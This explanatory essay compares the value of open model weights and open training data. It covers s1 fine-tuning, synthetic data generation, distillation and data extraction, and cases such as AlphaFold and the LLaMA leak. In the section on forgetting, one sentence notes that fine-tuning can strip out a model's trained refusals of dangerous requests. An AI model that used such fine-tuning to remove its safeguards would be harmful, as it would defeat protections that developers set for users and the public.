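The most striking result with a small dataset is probably in *s1*, where Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model, s1-32B, to reason about hard problems. They started with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and collected a worked solution to each from Google's Gemini. They removed badly formatted questions, then any that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long solutions.

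Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars, and at the November price it would be $20. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after fine-tuning. The last row adds "budget forcing", which extends the model's reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" when it would otherwise stop.

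| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| With budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the scores in the first column represent 8, 15 and 17 correct answers. Scores also improved on the other two tests, which are larger.

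Choosing the examples well mattered a lot. A model trained on a thousand random questions from the same pool answered 11 AIME problems correctly, and one trained on a thousand chosen only to cover many subjects answered 8, no better than the original model. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,160 at the November price, and gave no clear improvement over the selected thousand.

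The $20 doesn't cover most of the work. The team also had to gather the questions, pay for tens of thousands of long solutions, and have other models attempt the questions and grade the answers. But they published the final dataset, so other people can repeat the training on a different model without doing any of this. A published dataset of a thousand examples can therefore be very useful to someone who already has weights.

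Twenty dollars buys about 10¹⁹ operations, the amount Dwarkesh's team used for each of their small pretraining runs. Pretraining with that much compute produces a model that struggles with easy multiple-choice questions, while using it to fine-tune good weights produced a model that could solve half the problems in a difficult mathematics competition.

### Did the examples teach the skill?

Qwen's pretraining data, which ran to trillions of tokens, included a great deal of reasoning, and Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning only "activates" an ability the model already had. Yang (2026), one of the s1 researchers, goes further in the doctoral thesis *Continually self-improving AI*, arguing that post-training can't bring out anything the model didn't acquire in pretraining.

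One reason to believe them is that only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 dataset were correct. The model seems to have learned to work through a problem at length and check itself, more than it learned any particular mathematics. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result in a small controlled experiment. Its model had learned facts about a set of subjects but couldn't work out from a few examples which kind of fact the user wanted. Fine-tuning on some of the subjects taught it to do this for the others as well, without teaching it any new facts.

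If fine-tuning depends on existing abilities, it should fail when pretraining has not developed the ability it needs. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a model pretrained only on mathematical solutions without mistakes never learned to correct errors. LoRA couldn't add this ability, and full fine-tuning did so only when it ran for about as long as pretraining. This is consistent with s1, since Qwen's pretraining data presumably included many pages on which people noticed and fixed their own mistakes.

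*LittleLearner* (2026) tested a 5-billion-parameter model pretrained only on text up to the level of an American primary school. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped a little with primary-school problems and not at all with harder ones. The result shows that a few examples can do little when the model lacks the background knowledge, though fine-tuning might have done more.

Yang's claim that post-training can never add an ability is probably too strong. Another 32-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, got 72.6% on AIME, well above s1. The extra examples may have drawn out more of what was there or taught the model something new, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Allen-Zhu accepts that long enough reinforcement learning can expand what a model can do. Fine-tuning can also be so extensive that it amounts to more pretraining. Moonshot's Kimi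 K2 handled only text. To make K2.5, which also understands images, Moonshot trained K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, according to Willison. That took about half of all the computation in K2.5, by the rule of thumb.

A small dataset may make a model reliable at a task it already sometimes gets right. If the model never gets the task right, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward, as Thinking Machines Lab points out, and a thousand examples will probably teach it to imitate the style of a good answer without the substance. An individual can check which case applies in an afternoon, before paying for any training.

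### Adding knowledge and keeping old skills

Adding facts to a model is harder than changing how it behaves. Yang tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens, and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions without giving it the text. It answered 39.5% correctly before training and did slightly worse after further training on the texts themselves.

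Yang's explanation is that a model needs to see a fact in many forms before it can use it. Training data on a popular subject repeats the same information thousands of times in different words, while a person's own documents usually state each fact once. So Yang had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each article, then write about how pairs and triples of them were related. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, and training on the larger collection raised the score to 56.2%. The method also worked when a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the extra text, though scores were somewhat lower.

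By the rule of thumb, the training would take about 30 H100-hours, or $90. Generating 455 million tokens would cost at least another $120, even at the low price that hosts charge for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Yang also tested both models with retrieval. The original model scored 60.4%, and the fine-tuned model scored 62.6%. Retrieval is therefore the better starting point for most people who want a model to know their documents.

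A model can also lose skills while it learns new ones. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning often narrows what a model can do, while reinforcement learning keeps its skills more balanced. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that small reasoning models can stop writing out their reasoning altogether when fine-tuned on science questions whose answers show no working. A user might see better answers on the new subject before noticing that the model has become worse at mathematics. Fine-tuning can also remove restrictions that the developer trained into a model, such as refusing dangerous requests.

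The usual way to prevent forgetting is to mix in some of the text the model originally learned from, so released pretraining data is directly useful to someone who has the weights. Meta keeps Llama 3's training data private, so Yang used a public collection called RedPajama instead, which worked well enough for general text. A substitute may be harder to find for a developer's post-training data, from which a model learns much of its reasoning style. Someone fine-tuning Qwen has to guess what that data looked like, but Ai2 has published Olmo's, so anyone fine-tuning Olmo can mix in some of the original examples.

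### Trillion-parameter models

Fully fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model would take about 16 terabytes of memory, or 114 of NVIDIA's 141 GB H200 chips. LoRA on 4-bit weights needs far less. The trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking is a 594 GB download, which fits in the 1,128 GB of memory on eight H200s. Allen-Zhu's experiments imply a price of about $2.50 an hour for each H200, so a small team could rent eight for about $20 an hour.

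Software was the bigger problem. In March 2026 the company Workshop Labs described fine-tuning Kimi K2 Thinking on eight H200s. In a Hacker News thread started by addiefoote8, its staff called the open-source tools for models of this size "surprisingly pretty abysmal" and said the training code they had written themselves was 50 times faster. They planned to publish the code within two weeks, after checking whether it would make biological weapons much easier to develop, and they expected to find that it wouldn't.

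Moonshot had published the weights four months earlier under a licence that allowed people to modify them, but few individuals could have done so without months of engineering. Good free software would change this for everyone at once, much as better quantisation software let people run large models at home.

People can also pay someone else to handle the engineering. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* calls fine-tuning a leading model "genuinely hard" and offers to train LoRA adapters for K3 at a per-token price. The company can keep one copy of K3 in memory and attach many customers' adapters to it, so each extra adapter costs almost nothing to run. Some developers now release weights partly with this business in mind. Interconnects describes Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, as weaker than the best Chinese models of its size but a good starting point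 for fine-tuning, including through the company's own service, Tinker.

### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

Companies can adapt released weights on a different scale. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, released a programming model called Composer 2. A developer then found a reference to Kimi K2.5 in the identifiers that Cursor's service returned. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush confirms that Cursor started from K2.5. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor had used K2.5 through an authorised partnership with Fireworks AI.

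Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases. The company first continued K2.5's pretraining on code-heavy text to teach the model more about programming. It then used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model carried out programming tasks in a close copy of the real editor. Rush reports that models that predicted text better after the first phase also did better after the second, which is consistent with Allen-Zhu's view that post-training needs a capable starting point.

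Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute used to train Composer 2 went into its base model, K2.5, and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5 would put Cursor's share at about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, or 1.7 million times as many as s1 took. That would cost about $36 million at the November price. The real cost is uncertain because Robinson gave a round number and reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining.

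| Adapted model | Starting weights | Added data | Computing | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 65B | LLaMA 65B | About 9,000 conversations | 24 hours on one 48 GB card | A capable chatbot for 2023 |
| s1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 worked solutions | 7 H100-hours, $20 | AIME from 27% to 50% |
| Yang's model | Llama 3 8B | 455 million tokens, written from 1.3 million | ≈ 30 H100-hours, $90 | Questions on the documents from 39% to 56% |
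| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Undisclosed | ≈ 12 million H100-hours, $36 million | A commercial coding agent |

Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, also started from K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents and costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Individuals who subscribe to Cursor benefit from Moonshot's release even if they never download K2.5. But they can't build on Cursor's improvements, because the company offers the model only through its own editor and hasn't published the data it added.

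An individual could fine-tune K2.5 to follow the conventions of one codebase or to write in a particular style. Making it a much better programmer in general seems to take tens of millions of dollars, so Composer 2 is not an example of what an individual can do with K2.5.

### Each is worth more with the other

Economists call two goods complements if having one makes the other more valuable. With *V* as the best result a person can get from what they have, weights and fine-tuning data are complements if

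*V*(weights + data) − *V*(weights) > *V*(data) − *V*(neither).

In the s1 experiment, training on a thousand examples raised the model's number of correct AIME answers from 8 to 15, a gain of 7. Without the weights, a person could only have trained a new model on the examples. That model would almost certainly have scored zero, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and are hard to guess. The examples would then have given no gain over having no model at all.

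People without open weights can still use fine-tuning data, for example with OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. But the data does very little unless somebody supplies a trained model, whereas weights are useful without any fine-tuning data.

Individuals can also make fine-tuning data themselves, which they can't do with the weights of a large model. A translator may have thousands of finished translations, and a support worker may have years of answered questions. This data may be unlike anything others have, and much of it is too private to publish. When a developer releases weights, these people can fine-tune the model on data they already own. A public dataset helps most when a person has downloaded a model and knows what they want from it but has no good examples to train it on.

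## Can weights be turned into data, and data into weights?

A person who has a model but no examples to train it on can ask the model to write some, which takes only inference. The model learned by predicting its training text, so what it writes resembles that text. In the best-known experiment of this kind, researchers produced three million examples for about $360. Turning data into weights takes a training run, which costs about $4.1 million for a model as good as Olmo 3 32B.

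Most of the text a model generates differs from the text it was trained on. This may not matter for training another model, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model learned from.

### Asking a model for examples

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, found a very simple way to make fine-tuning data with an open-weight assistant. Developers train assistants on conversations in a fixed format, with one marker before the user's message and another before the reply. The method relies on these markers:

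1. The program gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. In training, a question or request always came next, so the model writes one.
2. The program adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model answers.
3. After many repetitions, the program removes duplicates and poor examples.

Earlier methods usually started from a few questions written by people, and the generated questions tended to be too similar to them. Xu and colleagues needed no starting questions. Llama 3 8B generated three million examples in 206 GPU-hours, at $0.12 per thousand examples, and the 70-billion-parameter version generated one million in 614 GPU-hours, at $1.10 per thousand.

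They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on 300,000 of these examples. The table compares the results with Meta's own assistant, which Meta trained on more than 10 million examples that it keeps private. The first column of scores shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred each model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length.

| Fine-tuning data for Llama 3 8B | Preferred to GPT-4 Turbo (%) | School maths (%) | MMLU (%) |
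|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 652,000 real conversations | 14.6 | 48.8 | 66.0 |
| 300,000 examples by Llama 3 8B | 22.7 | 52.2 | 64.5 |
| 300,000 examples by Llama 3 70B | 25.1 | 47.9 | 64.3 |
| The same, plus 150,000 on maths, code and reasoning | – | 63.1 | 65.7 |
| Meta's private data | 22.9 | 71.7 | 67.8 |

Models trained on the examples matched Meta's assistant in conversation but were much worse at maths. Asking specifically for maths, code and reasoning examples closed about two-thirds of that gap. A language model judged the conversations, so those scores may partly reflect a shared stylistic bias.

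### How much of the output is the original data?

Xu and colleagues suspected that the models were partly reproducing their training questions, but couldn't check because Meta's data is private. Barbero, Gu and colleagues tested this in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), using Ai2's OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They generated a million examples with the 13-billion-parameter model, again starting from the opening markers, and looked for the closest match to each among the 939,000 examples used in its supervised fine-tuning.

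The number of matches depended on how they measured closeness. Comparing the texts letter by letter found almost none. Comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, found at least ten times as many. In one case the model reproduced a maths question and its worked answer but changed the incorrect multiple-choice options. The letter-by-letter score was 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9, while the embedding score was 0.99.

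The model was more likely to reproduce a training example if the data contained many similar ones, such as several versions of the same puzzle.

To test whether the recovered data was useful, Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples and another on the original dataset. The copy trained on extracted data scored 78.5% on school maths, against 73.8% for the other, and was within about a point on MMLU. It did worse on harder maths (17.1% against 20.8%) and much worse at following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). The extracted examples were shorter, with 850 million tokens in total rather than 1.3 billion, and probably included too few that teach instruction-following. Google's Gemini 2.5 also filtered them, so the data's quality didn't come only from OLMo 2's weights.

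The same method worked on a model trained with reinforcement learning, which surprised the researchers because reinforcement learning never directly teaches a model to repeat the questions. They extracted 57,000 maths problems from the model and trained a fresh copy of its base model on them. The new model did about as well on four maths tests.

### Copying how a model reasons

A model can also write out its reasoning for another model to learn from, as Gemini did for s1. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this kind of distillation on a larger scale when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company had an intermediate version of R1 attempt each problem several times, then kept only the correct, readable solutions, about 600,000 in all. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, for a total of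 4.3 billion tokens.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller models from other companies on this data. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The last column estimates the cost of one pass over the data, using the rule of thumb for training and the November price of an H100, but DeepSeek made two or three passes.

| Model | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) | Cost of one pass |
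|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | – |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | $1,700 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | $740 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | $370 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | $80 |

An individual with $2,500 could afford to train any of these models except the largest, for which the budget would cover one pass. The smaller models lost little on MATH but a lot on the harder competition problems. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that they also did better than small models that DeepSeek had trained directly with reinforcement learning. The small models therefore gained more from a good teacher model than from reinforcement learning.

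DeepSeek published R1's weights but not the 800,000 examples. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how several outside groups made substitutes by collecting maths and programming problems, having R1 solve them and keeping the solutions that passed a check. For this purpose, the weights were nearly as good as the missing dataset. At the low price hosts charge for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 4.3 billion tokens of output would cost about $1,200, plus the cost of failed attempts.

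### Working backwards from the weights

People can also look for clues about the training data in the weights themselves. Many developers publish both a base model and a fine-tuned version, and the difference between the two sets of weights depends on the fine-tuning data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to select public text that could substitute for the fine-tuning data.

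Their program takes a large pool of public documents and has the fine-tuned model label each one. It works out how training on each document would shift the base model's weights, then picks a set whose combined shift points towards the fine-tuned model. Picking the best documents one at a time fails because the program would choose a thousand near-copies of the same thing.

The main tests used a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The table compares how accurately texts were classified by a model newly trained on 1,000 of these passages and by the model fine-tuned on 10,000 of the original examples.

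| Task | Random passages (%) | Selected passages (%) | Original data (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 65.6 | 80.1 | 88.3 | 64% |
| Encyclopedia topics (14 classes) | 40.2 | 59.9 | 88.0 | 41% |
| Film reviews (2 classes) | 55.2 | 63.8 | 80.9 | 33% |

None of the selected passages came from the original datasets, so the method recovered only a partial substitute for the data. It also requires the base model's weights, and Morris and colleagues tested it on models of at most 3 billion parameters. An individual with a modern model would get better examples with much less effort by asking the model to write them.

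*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to estimate how much of a model's fine-tuning data came from each source. It first blends the base model with the fine-tuned version to imitate the missing stages of training. In the best cases, the estimates of each source's share were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2, both small, old models.

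### What gets lost

All these methods recover fine-tuning data, or something like it. Pretraining data is far too big to recover. The estimates used for LoRA's capacity suggest that a network can memorise about two tokens per parameter, which is 26 billion tokens for OLMo 2 13B. Its pretraining files take up 22.4 terabytes, or about 5.6 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. The model could therefore memorise less than 0.5% of that text, but its capacity is 20 times the size of the fine-tuning data, which is 1.3 billion tokens.

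Rare facts are the first to go. If a fact turns up in a fraction *p* of everything the model writes, the chance that it is missing from *N* samples is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ *e*⁻ᵖᴺ.

A fact that appears on average once in a million samples has a 37% chance of being absent from a dataset of a million examples. A model trained on a dataset without the fact can't learn it from that data. If that model generates the next dataset, the fact is permanently lost, and the text becomes slightly more uniform with each round. Researchers call the severe form of this process "model collapse".

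Checking the output counteracts this decline. DeepSeek discarded wrong solutions by comparing them with correct answers, which added information that the model's own text didn't contain. A student model can even outperform its teacher. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once outperformed its larger Opus, and largely credits good distillation from Opus. But he also says that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's output make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

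Data generated from a model also loses the proportions of the original training data. More than half of the examples Xu and colleagues got from Llama 3 70B were requests for information, which may be some evidence about Meta's fine-tuning data but is almost no evidence about how much law, code or Tamil Meta used in pretraining.

Nobody can properly audit a model using text it has generated, either. If a model recites a long, distinctive passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes earlier work that treated exact matches of at least 50 tokens as strong evidence. But proving that a passage was absent is often difficult, even for models whose training data is partly known, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).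 Barbero and colleagues could measure what they had recovered only because Ai2 had published the original data.

### Closed models give away data too

Anthropic publishes neither Claude's weights nor its training data, but anyone who pays for Claude can save the text it writes and train a model on it. The terms of service forbid using that text to build a competing model. In practice, a company that sells a closed model's outputs a few thousand tokens at a time is still releasing a kind of data.

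In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert estimated that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens.

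An individual can do the same thing on a small scale. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3. At that price, a thousand examples as long as DeepSeek's would cost $80, and all 800,000 would cost about $65,000.

Closed models are less convenient teachers than open ones. The company's server adds the conversation markers, so users can't easily start a user's turn and have the model write the rest. Users also don't get the model's full set of probabilities for each token, which distillation in its original, stricter sense requires. Many companies now hide their models' reasoning as well. The solutions in the s1 dataset came from Gemini, but Google has since stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning. Lambert thinks this is probably because Google fears distillation. Someone who wanted to repeat s1 today would probably do better with an open-weight teacher.

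### How far does distillation close the gap?

In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei called distillation "much more compute-efficient" than training from scratch. He wrote that it can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, though not level with them. He was arguing for action against large-scale distillation of models like his own company's.

Nobody in this debate denies that distillation saves computation, and Epoch AI tried to estimate how much. On MATH, the distilled Qwen models matched models with orders of magnitude more pretraining computation, but on GPQA the saving was only several-fold. Distillation was also one of the methods behind Olmo 3's sixfold saving in training tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they came from. They recall facts less well, but people preferred the full GPT-5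 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation saves several times the computation across many abilities, but less than the tenfold gap that separates many Chinese and open-model companies from the leaders.

A several-fold saving could still be worth a few months. If leading developers use five times as much computation each year, and each unit of computation achieves ten times as much, effective computation grows 50-fold a year. At that rate, a threefold saving is worth about three and a half months of growth, and a fivefold saving about five. Across Epoch AI's range of twofold to fiftyfold for the tenfold figure, such savings are worth from about two months to eight. Amodei and Epoch AI may therefore be describing an effect of about the same size.

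They disagree more about whether distillation is the main reason that followers keep up. Open-weight models trail by about four months on Epoch AI's index, but that figure reflects everything their developers do, including their own research and copying published methods. The real gap may also be larger, since the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. A proper test would compare the same company's model with and without distilled data, and no company seems to have published one.

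People who build models tend to think distillation matters less than it used to. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that developers mainly use it early in post-training, to give a model its first examples of how to reason or use tools. Most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, where the model has to learn from its own attempts and another model's text can't replace them. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Claude Fable 5 also probably came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3. Lambert has an interest in open models because he helped build Olmo 3, but *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, gives much the same account. It says companies distil mainly because this is far cheaper than paying people to write examples. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese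 AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would temporarily set back some Chinese companies, independent ones most of all.

### Inkling and Kimi K2.5

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, has openly done this with its model Inkling. It pretrained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for all of Kimi K2.5's training. The company says on its website that it then fine-tuned Inkling on synthetic data from open-weight models, including K2.5. This stage used a small fraction of the computation. Most of the rest of post-training was reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

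Inkling was about level with its teacher, K2.5, on some tests and ahead on others. It scored 87.2% on GPQA Diamond against K2.5's 87.9%, and 77.6% against 76.8% on a test of fixing real software bugs. On a test of command-line work, it led 63.8% to 51.3%. So learning from K2.5 didn't limit Inkling to K2.5's level, but it's unclear from the scores how much the borrowed examples contributed. Thinking Machines Lab's account of the stages fits Lambert's description well.

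The company didn't need fraudulent accounts, because Moonshot had published the weights. Outsiders still can't inspect the examples. The general section on synthetic data in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* is one sentence, which says that the company generates and uses such data.

### Choosing one

A person who can have only the weights or only the data is usually better off with the weights. With a few hundred dollars, they can use the weights to make a decent substitute for the fine-tuning data, whereas making a decent substitute for the weights from the pretraining data would cost millions.

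This reasoning fails for anyone who needs the original text, such as an author looking for a particular book or a researcher who wants to retrain a model without one of its sources.

It can also fail when good weights are already available, as they are now, because existing models could write most of the examples that a new one could. But they can't write good text on subjects they know badly. Agaram scanned 625,048 pages of text, and samples from models trained on very little Tamil couldn't have replaced them.

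## What happened when one was released without the other?

If training is the main obstacle, public weights should help individuals immediately, while public data should help them mostly after an organisation with enough chips has trained on it and published the weights. Several well-known releases allow a test of this, because the developers published only the weights or only the data, and outsiders then tried to supply the other. The test is rough because the releases also differed in date, size and how much the developers explained.

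### ImageNet and two gaming cards

ImageNet contains more than 15 million photographs in about 22,000 categories. Its makers collected the photographs from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks. From 2010, researchers competed each year to build the best program for recognising what was in the pictures, using about 1.2 million of them as training data. They received the labelled images but had to train their own models.

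Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network was too big for one GTX 580 gaming card, which had 3 GB of memory, so they split it between two and trained it for five to six days.

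At full speed, each of the two cards could do about 1.6 × 10¹² operations a second, so the pair could do about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ in six days. One H100 can now do that many in little more than an hour. Kimi K2.5 took at least 3.5 million times as many operations.

The labels were much harder to get than the computing power. At ten seconds per picture, labelling 15 million pictures takes more than 40,000 hours. Once somebody else had paid for the labelling, a small team with ordinary graphics cards could train the best image-recognition model in the world. The Toronto team also put their training code online, so other people with similar cards could train their own networks.

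### From LAION-5B to Stable Diffusion

Image generators needed far more pictures and chips. In 2021 OpenAI released the weights of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, but not the 400 million captioned images it was trained on. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how a group called LAION used those weights to build a public substitute. Its software found captioned images in Common Crawl, scored each pair with CLIP, and discarded poor matches, which reduced about 50 billion images to just under 6 billion. Volunteers helped using their own computers, and the companies Hugging Face and Stability AI gave money.

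Most volunteers could not train a model on the collection. To check that the data was good enough, the team trained their own versions of CLIP on a German supercomputer, using between 128 and 400 A100 chips. Their largest model recognised 72.8% of ImageNet test pictures when trained on 400 million LAION pairs and 75.2% when trained on the 2.3 billion English ones, compared with 75.6% for OpenAI's CLIP.

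Stability AI and its academic partners trained Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions, on parts of LAION-5B and published the weights in August 2022. People could then run the model at home and fine-tune it to draw in a particular style. In a leaked memo published by Patel and Ahmad (2023) as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, a Google researcher credited the open model with product integrations, marketplaces and user interfaces that never appeared for OpenAI's closed DALL-E.

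A hobbyist could hardly have trained an image model from the LAION-5B dataset. It is a list of web addresses and captions, so anyone who wants to train on it must first download the pictures. If the pictures average 100 kilobytes each, the English part alone takes up 232 terabytes. Individuals could still use LAION's search page to see what kinds of pictures the dataset contained without training a model.

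### AlphaFold with and without its weights

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold models are a closer comparison, because the company gave away the weights of AlphaFold 2 and restricted those of AlphaFold 3. Both models predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and both were trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of about 200,000 structures that scientists determined by experiment, often over months.

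DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's weights but not its training code or all of its training data. It withheld its multiple sequence alignments, grids that line up related proteins to show which parts evolved together. These take a lot of computing to produce. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, many research groups therefore fine-tuned AlphaFold 2 instead of retraining it.

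An academic project called OpenFold filled the gap. It used four million hours of donated computing to produce new alignments, and released the first of them in June 2022 along with training code. *OpenProteinSet* reports that the retrained model scored 73.8 on a standard test, against 74.6 for AlphaFold 2, a difference well within the margin of error. Researchers could now study how such a model learns. A biologist who only wanted a protein's shape gained much less, since AlphaFold 2 was already available to download.

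AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. This time outsiders got a web page with a daily limit on predictions. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company with the same parent as DeepMind, kept the commercial rights. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. Isomorphic Labs says on its website that academics could get the code and weights from November 2024. Goddard (2024) told a mailing list, in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, that they had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval. The terms forbade commercial use, fine-tuning and distillation.

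By then other developers had built their own versions from the published method and the public archive. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, four months after AlphaFold 3 was announced. ByteDance released Protenix, and an MIT laboratory followed in November with Boltz-1. Chai Discovery reported a 77% success rate for Chai-1 on a test of predicting how drug-like molecules sit in proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, estimate that AlphaFold 3 took about four times as much computing to train as Boltz-1. They published Boltz-1's weights, code and data under a licence that allows commercial use.

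Individuals benefited from the release of Chai-1's weights. In the model card, Chai Discovery recommends a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, but says that users have also run the model on gaming cards.

OpenFold took longer because it wanted to publish everything. It released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025, 17 months after AlphaFold 3, and the OpenFold Consortium added the training data in March 2026. Understanding AI reports that the project had used about $17 million of donated computing, about $15 million of it to create the dataset. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 3 on experimental structures and tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions, and OpenFold had to produce its own predictions. Drug companies supported the project because they didn't want to depend on Google. Split 37 ways, as the article suggests, $17 million is about $460,000 each, which is reasonable for a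 drug company and roughly the most a small actor could spend.

The copies are good but not quite as good as the original. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* places Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, slightly below AlphaFold 3. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* cites a benchmark in which AlphaFold 3 was well ahead at fitting antibodies to their targets, with a 47.9% success rate. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium described OpenFold3 as competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of molecule.

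The developers also went beyond copying. *Boltz-2* predicts how tightly a potential drug binds to a protein, which matters a lot when choosing which drugs to test. The research institute Biohub (2026) released another open structure-prediction model, ESMFold2, in May 2026. Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, describes a fully open model released in August with 717 new experimental structures. Public data has clearly been very useful in this field, but mostly to start-ups, universities and research institutes.

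### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and let researchers apply for the weights. Access stayed restricted for about a week. Somebody then uploaded the weights to a file-sharing network, on 2 March according to iiab.live, a copy of Wikipedia, or 3 March according to the Google memo. The uploader needed only a copy of the files, not the chips used to train the models.

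Willison (2023) recorded the following days in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On 11 March a programmer ran the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny, cheap computer, at ten seconds per token. Two days later someone ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. By the time of the Google memo, the same kind of phone produced five tokens per second.

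The Stanford team released Alpaca on 13 March. They had paid OpenAI about $500 for the examples and spent less than $100 on three hours of training on eight A100s. The programmer Eric Wang then used LoRA to repeat the training within hours on a single RTX 4090. Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model from several universities, followed on 30 March and cost $300 to train. Its makers used ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

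A chart that Willison reproduces shows GPT-4's grades for these models on a scale where ChatGPT is 100%. LLaMA 13B got 68%, Alpaca 13B got 76%, and Vicuna got 92%, one percentage point behind Google's chatbot, Bard. Even the memo's enthusiastic author called the method suspect, and Dettmers and colleagues later gave good reasons to distrust such grades.

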